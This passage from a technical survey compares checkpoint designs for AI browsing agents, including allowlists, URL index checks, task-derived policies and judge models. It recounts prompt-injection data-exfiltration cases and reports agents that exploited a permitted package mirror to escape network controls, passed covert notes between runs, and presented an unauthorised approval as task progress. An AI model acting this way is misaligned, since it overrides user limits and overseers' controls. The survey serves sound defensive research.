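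### Permission for a domain is permission for the whole service

Even if a domain check matches correctly and runs on every hop, it establishes only where a request is going. A trusted domain may host content from anyone, and a large service offers many operations besides the one the user needs. SplitBench acknowledges this gap in its own system. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the rules list destinations, whereas a task requires particular operations there. An agent with permission to download a package from a site may also be able to read a published solution there, store data for a later run or attack the service itself.

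Houlamy and colleagues' main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were allowed to use a package mirror, a local server with copies of software packages, and they exploited vulnerabilities in it to get past the network controls. Earlier agents had used the mirror's shared credentials to build a message board and pass notes between runs. Houlamy and colleagues note that a rule restricting only destinations would have prevented neither the bypass nor the message board, since both went through a permitted service.

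SplitBench's good test results do not address this gap. No attack succeeded through a flaw in the framework, but the developers had told the attacking model to leave the proxy alone and not to send data to outside services. They reviewed the proxy's code separately and excluded the misuse of permitted services from the threats SplitBench is meant to stop.

Allowlists in commercial products have had similar problems. Willison describes two cases found by the security firm PromptArmor. The default allowlist in Google's Antigravity, a coding tool with a browser, included a public site that records incoming requests, so an attacker could collect data there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, could send traffic only to listed domains, but one of these was for Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor showed that an agent could use the API to upload the user's files to the attacker's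 account.

The Cowork case would be hard to fix with a more detailed address rule, because the domain and path are the same whether the files go to the user's account or someone else's. According to Willison in *Claude API*, an allowlist protects data only if nobody can use any of the listed domains to carry data out. Few interactive websites meet that condition, because a site that accepts comments, messages or uploads can pass data to other people. The hotel's booking form could do so too.

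One remedy is to restrict which operations the checkpoint allows. SplitBench does this for the AI provider's interface, which the agent needs to run. A separate relay adds the account credentials and, by default, forwards only requests for model output. The agent therefore can't use the provider's file storage or its hosted web search, whose traffic would bypass SplitBench's proxy. Building such a relay is reasonable for one well-known service, but nobody could build one for every site a browsing agent might visit.

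Houlamy and colleagues suggest judging individual requests, as ceLLMate does in the browser. They expect this to narrow the gap, but it would require the proxy to inspect encrypted traffic.

### OpenAI's alternative: has this exact address been public before?

For links that its agents open automatically, OpenAI checks whether the exact address was already public, independently of the user's conversation, rather than whether the site is trustworthy. It keeps an index of addresses that its crawler has found on the open web. The crawler works like a search engine's and has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.

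When an agent is about to fetch an address, the system looks for it in the index. If the address is there, the agent can load it without asking. If it is missing, the system treats it as unverified and either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user can read the address in the warning and decide whether to open it.

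Checking whether a crawler has already recorded the exact URL limits leaks because an attacker usually needs a new URL, such as one with the user's email address in the query string. The crawler never had access to the conversation, so it is very unlikely to have recorded that site with that email address. The lookup fails even if the site has an excellent reputation. The check also does not have to recognise private data, which could be a name, a document title or an encoded string that looks like noise.

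The argument works only if the index is independent. Willison explains that Anthropic's fetch tool had a comparable rule, under which it could open only exact addresses that the user had entered or the companion search tool had returned. In practice, it also accepted links from pages it had already fetched. An attacker who writes a page also chooses its links, so the researcher Ayush Paul was able to use this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had removed the exception by mid-July 2026.

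OpenAI's check still allows a smaller leak, because the agent's choice between known addresses can reveal information. If an attacker has *N* pages in the index, one visit can convey at most log₂ *N* bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 pages. A query string of several hundred characters can carry well over a thousand bits. But small leaks can add up over many permitted requests. OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges the problem, according to a security researcher's commentary, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The researcher, who first reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the new design a significant improvement. He suggests storing responses for a while or barring repeat visits to the same address, either of which would make the remaining leak harder to exploit.

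The commentary also describes gaps in the coverage of an earlier link check, which OpenAI introduced in December 2023. The researcher found places where the company had not applied it, including its macOS and iOS apps. A check of this kind protects only the products and tools whose developers remember to call it. Placing it at a checkpoint that all traffic must pass would reduce the risk of leaving some of them unprotected.

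The design's effectiveness also depends on how people respond to the warnings. OpenAI's post gives no figures for false blocks, prevented leaks or users' responses. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent refused when asked once to approve a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic was arguing for automatic approval at the time, and approving a command differs from opening a link. Still, the result supports OpenAI's concern that people will click through warnings, and it suggests that telling the agent to find another source is safer where the task allows it.

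Browsing tasks will often produce unverified addresses for innocent reasons. Request (a) contains the dates of the stay and the number of guests, and a crawler may never have recorded that exact combination. The hotel's photograph in (b) and the booking terms in (f) are more likely to be in the index, because their addresses may be the same for every visitor. According to the commentary, ChatGPT apparently also accepts an address if the user typed it into the chat. That helps with the hotel's front page but not with addresses that the site's search form creates later.

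OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address when an agent fetches something. The check does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe overall. The company treats it as one layer alongside monitoring, continued attack testing and training against prompt injection. OpenAI has also added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that further restricts outbound requests. Willison takes the existence of this setting to mean that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

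The booking form in (e) could be sent to a public address that every guest's browser uses, with the name, email address and dates in the request body. Checking only the address against the index would not show that the request contains personal details or that the user had asked the agent to stop before submitting them.

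## How can a request be tested against the user's task?

A relevance check, unlike a domain check, uses the user's task. It takes the task *u* in the user's own words, the history *h* of what the agent has done and read so far, and the new request *r*, and must determine whether *r* serves *u*, given *h*. A request serves the task if it carries out part of the task, or if the browser must send it to display a page or finish a step that carries out part of the task. The hotel's page in (a) meets the first condition, and the room photograph in (b) meets the second.

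The agent's earlier actions can change the result of the test. Request (d) goes to a domain that nobody has mentioned, so it looks suspicious when compared with the task alone. But the log shows that the agent had just clicked "guest reviews", and reviews help people choose hotels, so the request may be innocent. It could still be malicious, because an attacker could have written the link's label.

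There are two main ways to build the check. One derives a policy *P*(*u*) from the task before the agent opens any web page, then allows *r* only if *P*(*u*) covers it. The other has a judge model evaluate each request as it arrives, based on the request, a statement of what the agent is supposed to do, and perhaps part of the history. No page can influence a policy that existed before the page loaded, but the policy must already cover everything the task will need. A judge model can evaluate requests that nobody predicted, but its input may have to include text written by an attacker.

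### ceLLMate: choosing a policy from the task

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies the first design to web browsers. Its system, ceLLMate, is a Chrome extension that checks HTTP requests and ignores the agent's clicks and keystrokes. Rules about clicks are hard to write because a click on the same spot can open an email on one page and delete one on another. An agent can also get round such rules by accident. When the team blocked an agent from navigating directly to a certain site, the agent ran a web search and clicked on the result. An Amazon order, however, ends in a POST to a recognisable address whichever button the agent pressed.

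The process has six steps:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches kinds of request to named actions. On Amazon, a GET for the cart page is `ViewCart`, and a POST to the order address is `PlaceOrder`.
2. The developers, or someone else the user trusts, write policies about these actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it on a condition, such as a maximum order total.
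3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model predicts which websites the task needs. It reads only the task.
4. For each website, the model reads the task and the available policies, then picks the smallest set that would let the agent finish. If the task is to view the cart and check out if the total is under $50, it picks the policy for viewing the cart and the one for limited purchases, and sets the limit to 50.
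5. The user reviews the selection and can change it. After that it stays fixed unless the user updates it.
6. The extension intercepts each request, looks it up in a table built from the policies, and allows or refuses it. The table also covers outside servers that the website's developers have listed, such as those that hold product photographs.

Some conditions depend on information that isn't in the request. Amazon's order total, for example, appears on the checkout page, so ceLLMate reads it there and stores it until the order request arrives. A $50 limit on each order would still let an agent place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count matching requests and stop allowing them after a set number.

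For step 4 to select a "smallest" policy, one of the policies that cover a given action must be contained in all the others. Meng and colleagues require only that a site's policies form a partial order, with one policy below another if the actions it allows are a subset of the other's. Any collection of different sets meets that requirement, so it doesn't guarantee a smallest policy.

If the Lisbon hotel had a good sitemap, ceLLMate would handle most of the errand well. It would allow (a) as a room viewing, and (b) if the hotel had listed its content delivery network. It would refuse (d), since it denies requests to unrelated domains by default. It could also refuse (e) if the sitemap identified that POST as a booking, because the task rules out submitting one. A decrypting proxy could use much the same table, though without the totals that ceLLMate reads from pages. But a small hotel is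 unlikely to write an agent sitemap. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection they had without ceLLMate.

### How well the policies fit

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks from shopping, travel and software-development sites. Two researchers had labelled the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. A separate set of tasks tested whether models could predict the right websites. These are the main results:

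| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts no website when the task names none | 97.1% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Predicts the right website when the task names one | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Selects the right policies, shopping (149 tasks) | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Selects the right policies, travel (36 tasks) | 100% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Selects the right policies, software development (24 tasks) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
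| Gets both policies and values right, shopping (32 tasks) | 96.9% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

The mistakes can make the permissions too narrow or too broad. One model treated a wishlist as a shopping cart because the task mentioned a price limit. In another task, the agent had to create a list and then rename it, but the model left out the permission to rename, which would have stopped the agent halfway. In other cases the model granted permissions that the task did not need, which would give an attacker more to exploit.

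These scores are good, but the tasks suit the method. The team rewrote tasks from an existing benchmark to name the website naturally and include realistic limits, details people often leave out. The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' labels, not how often an agent could finish its task under the selected policies.

To test enforcement, the team wrote 12 scripts that performed an attacker's actions on GitLab, a site for software projects. Each script behaved like an agent that an attacker had fully taken over, so the result did not depend on whether an injection worked on a particular model. ceLLMate blocked all 12, which is strong evidence that the extension enforces a correct policy. However, all 12 attacks needed actions that the policy excluded. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't prevent misuse of a permitted action. For example, an agent that may comment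 on an issue can post anything in the comment.

The extension adds little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 (15% longer). An agent's own model calls usually take much longer than that. Writing the sitemaps is the larger burden. The team wrote theirs for GitLab by hand, covering 51 operations, while GitLab documents roughly 190.

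### Chrome's lists of origins

Chrome's agent uses a design somewhere between a fixed policy and a judge. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that a trusted component decides which origins are relevant to the task, and that it can admit more while the agent works. The result is a pair of lists called Agent Origin Sets:

- The agent's model may take in content from a read-only origin. If an advertisement comes from an origin outside the lists, Chrome does not pass it to the model.
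- The agent may also click and type on a read-writable origin.

Together, the lists limit which data a hijacked agent could obtain and where it could send them. In the Lisbon errand, a review site might be read-only and the two hotels' sites both readable and writable.

The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, which can mislead it, so it can only propose origins. A gating function admits them, and it receives no untrusted page content. When the planner proposes visiting a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, another model, checks whether the visit is relevant. Chrome adds the origin and starts loading the page only after approval. If a page navigates to a new origin on its own, as in (d), the same critic checks that too.

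The critic mainly checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's raw content, so an instruction planted in the page can't reach it directly. But the planner may already have followed that instruction in proposing the action, and the critic then has to detect the problem with less context than the planner had. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

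The agent still sends page requests to a read-only origin, and the URLs in those requests could leak data. Chrome therefore has a separate rule that restricts model-written URLs to known, public ones, much like OpenAI's index check.

Parker gives no error rates for the design. When Google announced it in December 2025, the company had built only a simpler version that tracked the read-writable list, and it planned to tune the system after seeing how it affected real tasks.

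Comparing origins is also a crude way to judge what an agent does with data. *SPIDES* (2026), which describes a system for tracking information inside browser agents, gives an example in which an agent has to check a discount on a speaker by copying the product's name from a deals website to a shopping search engine. A rule against moving any data between origins would block this useful transfer. In another example, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The same rule would allow this because the address and the profile are on the same origin. *SPIDES* blocks the final step because the agent has read untrusted text and the action requires a trusted context.

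*Prismata* (2026) applies a task-based policy to parts of a page. A model that receives only the task decides which kinds of content the agent will need, such as the site's own text, users' reviews or advertisements. Cancelling a subscription shouldn't require reviews, so the system removes them before the agent reads the page. If the agent needs reviews, it can read them but not interact with them. Removing content could prevent some bad requests by hiding the instructions that would cause them, but the system does not check the requests themselves.

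### CrabTrap: asking a model about the request

Brex's *CrabTrap* describes an open-source proxy that uses a judge model to check an agent's traffic. Brex, a financial technology company, published the proxy in April 2026 after using it with its own office agents. The proxy decrypts each HTTPS request and first compares its address, and optionally its method, with a set of fixed rules. If a rule matches, the proxy allows or denies the request within microseconds. If one matching rule allows the request and another denies it, the proxy denies it.

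Requests that match no rule go to the judge. It receives the method, address, headers and body, along with a plain-language policy the operator has assigned to that agent. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

The proxy limits how much of the request the judge reads. It passes on at most 4 KB of headers, with the security-related ones first, so that an attacker can't bury the policy under junk. It cuts bodies off at 16 KB and tells the judge when it does. For a multipart message, such as a form with attached files, the judge gets a structured summary of each part. The booking form in (e) would easily fit within these limits. With a large upload, the judge would have to decide without reading everything the agent was sending.

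CrabTrap also encodes the request as structured data, so that text from an address or body can't escape its field and appear as part of the judge's instructions. The judge still reads the words inside the field, and they can still influence it, so Brex's claim that this prevents prompt injection is too strong. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, similarly objected that the encoding and size limits reduce the exposure but don't remove it.

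Openfort's *CrabTrap*, a public copy of the project, lists further limits. The proxy doesn't examine responses, and it checks the request that opens a WebSocket but not the messages that follow. It can't ask a person for approval. If the judge model is unavailable, the proxy by default refuses any request that no rule covers, though an operator can choose to let them through.

A separate agent can study past traffic and draft the policy, and the operator can replay old requests to see which decisions would change. Brex reports that policies drafted from a few days of traffic agreed with human judgement on "the vast majority" of requests held back for testing, but it gives no exact figure and no rates for misses or false blocks. If the browsing agent was already doing something it shouldn't, a policy drafted from its traffic may permit it.

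In one deployment at Brex, fewer than 3% of requests reached the judge. The company's agents settle into regular patterns, which operators can turn into fixed rules. As with AgentBouncer, a browsing agent would probably need the judge more often.

### What a judge needs to know

CrabTrap's judge checks whether a request fits the agent's assigned policy, which may not mention what the user has just asked for. It therefore tests whether the request is relevant to the agent's job rather than the user's current task. The difference may be small for an agent with one narrow job. But a general browsing agent could receive almost any task, so a policy written in advance would have to allow almost anything.

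*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the user's request helps a model judge whether an agent's tool calls stay within the limits of its task. The agents tested computer systems for security flaws, a job in which the client states what the tester may and may not touch. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs and found that 7.7% went outside the limits. Eight judge models then classified the calls, each with five different amounts of context.

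When the judges had only a general policy and the proposed call, their median recall for violations was 0.5%. Adding the user's request raised recall to between 60% and 94%, which is strong evidence that a judge needs to know the task. These results don't show how well CrabTrap works, because its policies are specific to an agent, while the judges had one generic set of rules for every task.

Adding history beyond that point did not always help. The table gives recall, precision (the share of flagged calls that really were violations) and cost for two of the judges.

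| What the judge received | GLM-5.2: recall / precision | Cost per 1,000 calls | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall / precision | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General policy only | 0% / 0% | $0.79 | 0.5% / 40.0% | $3.01 |
| Plus the user's request | 78.8% / 40.3% | $1.38 | 80.8% / 42.0% | $2.03 |
| Plus earlier tool calls | 87.2% / 50.1% | $3.22 | 42.8% / 58.3% | $4.37 |
| Plus summaries of the results | 86.3% / 50.7% | $4.81 | 40.3% / 59.2% | $7.51 |
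| Full transcript | 86.2% / 52.9% | $6.01 | 43.6% / 58.2% | $8.07 |

GLM-5.2 improved when it received the earlier calls, while Sonnet flagged less and missed over half the violations. An operator would need to test the chosen model with the exact context it will receive. Even the best F1 score, 0.66 for GLM-5.2 with the full transcript, was below the human experts' average of 0.78, with each expert scored against the majority of the others. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

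An attacker also has more ways to reach a judge that sees the history, because earlier tool results can include text from web pages. Caldwell and colleagues did not test whether such text could manipulate their judges, and they warn that the scores with more context should be treated as an upper limit on what the extra history safely adds.

One compromise is to give the judge only the history that explains the request. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sends its judge the user's prompt, the proposed tool call, a few earlier calls, and a record of where each value in the call came from. If a value came from an untrusted source, the judge also gets a short excerpt of that source, labeled as data. The judge has instructions to treat any commands in the excerpt as a sign of attack. In the Lisbon errand, a similar record could show that the email address in (e) came from the user, or that the long query string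 in (d) came from the hotel's page.

### How the two designs compare

| | Policy derived from the task | Judge model for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Low. It refuses needs that nobody anticipated and may depend on descriptions written by each site | High. It can weigh an unfamiliar site or an unexpected step |
| Delay | A few model calls at the start, then quick lookups | Possibly seconds for each request that no fixed rule covers |
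| Cost | Mostly the work of writing and updating site descriptions and policies | From under $1 to about $18 per 1,000 calls in Caldwell and colleagues' test, when the judge received the user's request |
| Exposure to prompt injection | Pages can't change the policy, but can steer the agent within it | The request itself may contain an attacker's words, and history adds more |

Judging every request quickly becomes expensive on ordinary web pages. Given only the task and the request as context, the judges in *ScopeJudge* cost between about $0.76 and $4.20 per 1,000 calls. At those prices, judging 50 requests from a single page would cost roughly 4 to 21 cents. This estimate is rough because tool calls and web requests differ in length, but the cost helps explain why CrabTrap and AgentBouncer both put fixed rules in front of the judge.

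A sensible arrangement for a browsing agent would use a task-based policy for actions with serious consequences, fixed rules for routine page files, and a judge for unfamiliar requests to read something. The judge could then approve a visit to a new review site but not a purchase.

### Cases that strain both designs

Suppose the user does want to book the hotel, and the hotel takes payment through another company's website. The task requires the payment company, but the user has never mentioned it and may not know its name. A policy based only on the task would probably leave it out, unless the hotel's developers had listed it. In Chrome, the critic would have to approve the new origin, and the agent would also try to pause for the user before paying. A judge at the proxy would detect card details going to an unfamiliar domain, as it would in a theft. It would need reliable evidence that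 the hotel uses that payment company, which text on the web page can't provide.

For the original errand, whether to allow a payment request depends on what the browser is sending. A booking page may load the payment company's card form as soon as it opens. Fetching that form can be a normal part of preparing the booking, but sending the user's card details would go beyond preparation. A rule that allows or blocks all requests to the payment company would get one of these cases wrong.

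A useful search often leads to sites that are hard to list in advance. An agent comparing the hotels might look up the city's tourist tax or check whether there is building work next door. ceLLMate requires the user to name each website, and it treats "purchase a coffee maker" as too vague because it doesn't say where. Under that rule, a request to find a good hotel anywhere on the web would get no permissions. A judge handles this better, although almost any site can seem relevant to a broad enough search. Treating reading and acting separately, as Chrome's design does, helps because the agent can then read widely without being able to submit forms on every site it visits.

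Background requests raise a different problem, because no task mentions them. The photograph in (b) comes from a domain with no obvious connection to hotels, so a judge that receives only the task and the request might refuse it. The analytics message in (c) does not help the user choose a hotel, but some sites may not work properly if the checkpoint blocks it. Allowing every request that a relevant page makes would let an attacker who controls the page send data anywhere. ceLLMate instead relies on the site's developers to list the outside servers they need. This is safer, but developers may include servers for their own benefit. The example list for Amazon includes a domain for its advertising system as well as those for its images.

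When a task is vague, the content of a web page can determine which requests count as relevant. If the user says "follow the commands on this website", every command there is literally relevant, including any that an attacker added. ceLLMate grants no access when the task is unclear. *Agent-Sentry* discusses a less extreme case, in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a file. The account number has to come from the file, so refusing all values from untrusted sources would make the task impossible. But an attacker could have added a different account number to the same file. *Agent-Sentry* has its judge decide from the excerpt. This may work if the planted text looks like an instruction, but the judge may miss an attack that only replaces the number.

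### Relevance is not permission

A request can help with the user's task and still be unauthorised. Suppose the user asks for a report, and the agent finds a colleague's password in a shared document and uses it to download the report. The download is relevant to the task, but neither the user nor the colleague gave permission to log in that way. Whether a request helps with the task is therefore a separate question from whether someone with the authority to approve the action has approved it.

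Most of the violations in *ScopeJudge* are calls that would help with the user's task but cross a limit in the request. Caldwell and colleagues designed the tasks so that the most direct way to reach the goal crossed such a limit. A judge that checked only whether a call would help would have approved many of the calls it was supposed to stop, so it also had to check whether the call did something the user had ruled out.

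Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested whether agents would take an unauthorised action when a web page made it seem relevant. In one scenario, the user asked an agent only to summarise a page about exporting billing records. A short note on the page presented approving another company's access to the user's account as a necessary step. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide gave an outside address where the service would send the account's billing events. Without a defence, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. They never attempted it in the 92 runs with harmless notes.

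One of the agents reported the approval as progress on the user's task. Any relevance check that accepted the page's account of what the task needed could make the same mistake. Telling the model that only the user's task could authorise access helped somewhat, but 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. When the pages labelled the parties' roles and used more familiar security terms, only 1 of 10 succeeded. A test with obvious labels could make such an instruction look much more effective than it is.

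Hossen's defence moves the decision outside the model. Before the agent starts, the system fixes an "authority envelope", the set of exact permissions that the task grants. A permission for account access specifies the company, the account and the extent of the access, while one for billing events specifies the receiving address. The service then refuses any request that doesn't match these permissions. In all 70 attack runs, the agents still sent the unauthorised request, and the service refused it. All 73 runs in which the user had authorised the action succeeded.

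When the user authorised access to one account and the page requested access to another with a similar name, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs. GPT-5.5 detected the difference and did not try to approve it in any of its eight runs. An envelope that specified only the company would have let Haiku's requests through.

These results show that the comparison works when the envelope is correct. Hossen's program recognised only the two forms of authorised task used in the experiment, so the experiment didn't test whether software can derive a correct envelope from whatever people type. The 100% success rate for attacks also depended on direct, visible notes. When the note was less direct and less prominent, 4 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on the version with labelled pages.

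The envelope also makes vague tasks less convenient. "Complete any pending setup tasks" does not authorise any particular address, so the service refuses the one in the guide even if it is legitimate. The user has to repeat the task with the address included. Hossen did not measure how often this would happen. Repeating the task seems reasonable when the request would grant permanent access to billing data, but people would soon tire of it if every search worked that way.

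Refusing the request doesn't undo the attack's influence on the agent. In 49 of the 53 blocked attacks that sought account access, the agent's final answer listed approving that access as a next step for the user. A user who followed this advice would give the attacker the access that the check had blocked. Hossen therefore recommends that users receive the service's decision directly rather than through the agent's summary.

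A network checkpoint can make some of these comparisons. A request to register an address for billing events contains that address, so a proxy can compare it with the one the user authorised. A request to approve account access may not contain the company's name or the account, because the service already has those details on its server. In that case, only the service can make the full comparison. The booking form in (e) is similarly hard to check. The user has clearly withheld permission to submit it, but unless the hotel has documented what the POST does, the checkpoint can't be sure whether the request would save a draft or book the room.

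## What do content types and methods reveal about a request?

The booking form in (e) goes to the right hotel and concerns the right trip, so a check of its destination or topic may well let it through. Content-type analysis looks instead at what kind of data the request carries, what kind comes back, and which method the sender chose. In (e), this shows a form with personal details leaving the sandbox. Simple rules can check these properties on every request with little computation and pick out the few requests that need a closer look.

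### Format and subject matter

"Content type" can mean technical format, such as a web page, a JPEG image, a completed form or an executable program. It can also mean subject matter, such as gambling, weapons or adult material. A casino's home page has the same format as a hotel's, and a PDF can contain booking terms or instructions for making a weapon.

Data formats have standard labels called media types, or MIME types. Each has a general type and a subtype, as in `text/html`, `image/jpeg` or `application/pdf`. The label indicates both the format and how the recipient should process the data, according to *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022). This document, also known as RFC 9110, is the current standard for what HTTP messages mean.

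Subject matter has no reliable label, so a filter has to infer it. Category databases infer it from the domain before the request goes out. A page classifier instead scores the returned text for each category and withholds the page if a score passes a threshold. This works better on sites that cover many subjects, but it requires decryption and runs only after the request has been sent. It can also confuse a page that offers something with a page that discusses it. For example, a charity's advice for problem gamblers shares much of its vocabulary with a casino's website.

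Format rules help stop malicious downloads and unwanted uploads, while subject-matter rules let an operator keep agents away from certain material no matter what the user asks. Microsoft's web filter for company networks can apply a subject-matter rule to agents alone. Its documentation page *Configure Web Content Filtering* explains how to block AI agents from sites in the social networking category while leaving the sites open to people.

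### Who sets each signal

A checkpoint has five main clues to format, and their value depends on who controls them.

| Signal | Who sets it | When the checkpoint has it |
|---|---|---|
| Request's Content-Type header | The browser, a page's script or another program in the sandbox | Before the request leaves |
| File ending in the address | Whoever wrote the address, usually the site | Before the request leaves |
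| Sec-Fetch-Dest header | The browser | Before the request leaves |
| Response's Content-Type header | The server | After the server answers |
| The bytes of the file | Whoever made the file | After the server answers |

A request's Content-Type header labels the format of the data in its body. An ordinary web form usually sends `application/x-www-form-urlencoded`, a form with an attached file sends `multipart/form-data`, and a script often sends `application/json`. An honest site has little reason to mislabel its requests, but a hostile page's script can often choose the label, so the header is weak evidence that a body is harmless.

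The file ending in a web address is even weaker evidence of what a request will return. Fielding and colleagues point out that web addresses need not correspond to files. The server may run a program when it receives the request and return whatever the program produces, so an address that ends in `.pdf` may not return a PDF, and an address with no ending may return an installer. A checkpoint can use the ending as an early warning, since refusing an address that ends in `.exe` takes almost no effort, but the lack of a suspicious ending is very weak evidence that the request is safe.

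The Sec-Fetch-Dest header indicates how a browser will use the resource it requests. *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a draft from the web standards body W3C, defines this header, which all current browser engines support. The value is `document` for a page in the main window, `iframe` for a page inside another page, `image` for a picture and `empty` for data that a script requests with the browser's standard `fetch()` function.

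A page's scripts can't change this header, because browsers reserve all header names that begin with `Sec-`. A hostile page therefore can't pass off a script's request for data as an image load. But it can load a real image from an address that contains stolen data, and the header will correctly read `image`. Other programs in the sandbox can set the header to any value, and browsers leave it off most requests to unencrypted sites.

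W3C designed the header so that servers could protect themselves. A bank's server, for example, could refuse a money transfer requested by an image tag on a web page. A checkpoint can apply similar logic to outbound traffic. If the browser asked for an image and the server returned a program, something is wrong, whichever site the program came from.

The response's Content-Type header comes from the server, which may belong to an attacker. Legitimate servers can also send the wrong type, as Fielding and colleagues acknowledge. A false label can still limit the damage if the browser follows it, because a browser that treats a program as a picture will just fail to display it. That protection disappears if the agent has another tool that can save and run the file.

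A file's bytes are harder to fake than its declared content type. A PDF normally starts with the characters `%PDF-`, and a standard Windows program starts with `MZ`. If an attacker changes those two letters, Windows won't run the file as a program. A checkpoint that inspects bytes must first undo any compression the server applied, which the Content-Encoding header describes.

Even a file's bytes may not settle its type. Fielding and colleagues note that different media types often share a format and differ only in how the recipient should process the data. Word documents and Java program packages, for instance, are both ZIP archives. Some browsers inspect the data and override the server's label, a practice called MIME sniffing, so the checkpoint may approve a file as one type and the browser may process it as another. The same can happen when a message has two conflicting Content-Type headers,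 because programs handle the error differently. Refusing contradictory messages is more cautious, but it blocks some badly configured sites.

### A response's type comes too late to stop a leak

The checkpoint can check the type of a response only after the server has received the request. This is soon enough to stop a download. In (f), the checkpoint can hold the file and discard it if it is a program instead of a PDF. It could also discard whatever the unfamiliar site in (d) returns, but the site would already have the several hundred characters in the query string.

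A checkpoint could look up a file's type before the download by sending an HTTP HEAD request, which asks for a response's headers without its content. But a HEAD request sends the same address to the same server as the download would, including any private data in the address. A hostile server could also give one type in reply to HEAD and send something else in reply to the later GET.

### Spending the expensive checks on a few requests

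Taken together, the signals separate routine page loading from requests that submit or download something. If the hotel's website works in the usual way, the six requests would look like this:

| Request | Method | Sec-Fetch-Dest | Type of request body | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Room page | GET | `document` | No body | HTML |
| (b) Photograph | GET | `image` | No body | JPEG or another image format |
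| (c) Analytics report | POST | `empty` | JSON or plain text | Little or no content |
| (d) Redirect to the unfamiliar site | GET | `document` | No body | Unknown until the site answers |
| (e) Booking form | POST | `document`, or `empty` if a script sends it | Form data or JSON | HTML or JSON |
| (f) Booking terms | GET | `document` | No body | PDF |

The two possible values for (e) hint at what happened in the browser. When the browser submits a form in the ordinary way, it loads a new page, so the value is `document`. The value `empty` means that a script sent the data, perhaps while the agent was still typing. But many sites use a script to send the form after someone presses the button, so the agent may have pressed it even when the value is `empty`.

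Most of a page's requests are usually like (b). They fetch images, fonts, style sheets and scripts, and have no body. Fixed rules can handle these requests, so a judge model only has to check the rest. If the rules handled 45 of a page's 50 requests, a judge as slow as AgentBouncer's would delay the page by about 17 seconds instead of nearly three minutes.

An image request can still leak data through its URL, so the fast route needs its own conditions. A rule might require the domain to pass its check and the query string to be short, and send everything else to the judge. Scripts need more caution than images because they can make further requests after they load, although those requests must also pass the checkpoint.

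File uploads are often easy to recognise. A `multipart/form-data` body consists of separate parts, so the checkpoint can allow a form's text fields and hold an attached file for review. A rule that checks only for this format will miss some uploads, because a script can put a file's contents inside JSON. Body size is a useful second clue, since a booking form rarely needs several megabytes.

Program downloads are the simplest case for a browsing agent. An agent comparing hotels doesn't need an installer, so the checkpoint can refuse one from any site without consulting a judge. The same rule would wrongly block a printer driver that the user had asked the agent to download, so the operator would need to allow an exception for that task.

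### What HTTP means by a safe method

An operator might want to let an agent read the web without changing anything on it, and HTTP methods seem to offer a way to do this. The HTTP standard calls a method "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe in this sense, while POST, PUT (which replaces what is stored at an address) and DELETE (which removes it) are not.

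Fielding and colleagues write that the distinction between safe and unsafe methods lets a client restrict the automatic use of unsafe methods when it is processing content that may be untrustworthy. This suits browsing agents well. The distinction is also meant to let search engines follow links without accidentally placing orders or deleting pages.

However, the definition covers only what the client asks for, and a server may do more. Most servers log each request, and opening an advertisement often charges the advertiser. The standard allows both because the client didn't request these side effects and can't be held accountable for them. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't protect a user whose agent triggers a harmful side effect.

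Some websites also misuse GET. Fielding and colleagues give the example of content-editing software that uses addresses such as `page?do=delete`. If opening that address deletes the page, an agent can destroy content just by following a link. The standard requires the site's owner to disable such actions for safe methods, but the protocol can't enforce this. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, adds that web server software such as Apache or Nginx can't enforce it either, so compliance depends on whoever wrote the application running on the server.

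A form can also use GET, and then the browser puts what the user typed in the URL. If the Lisbon hotel had built its booking form this way, (e) would be a GET with the user's name and email address in the query string, and a rule based on methods would allow it.

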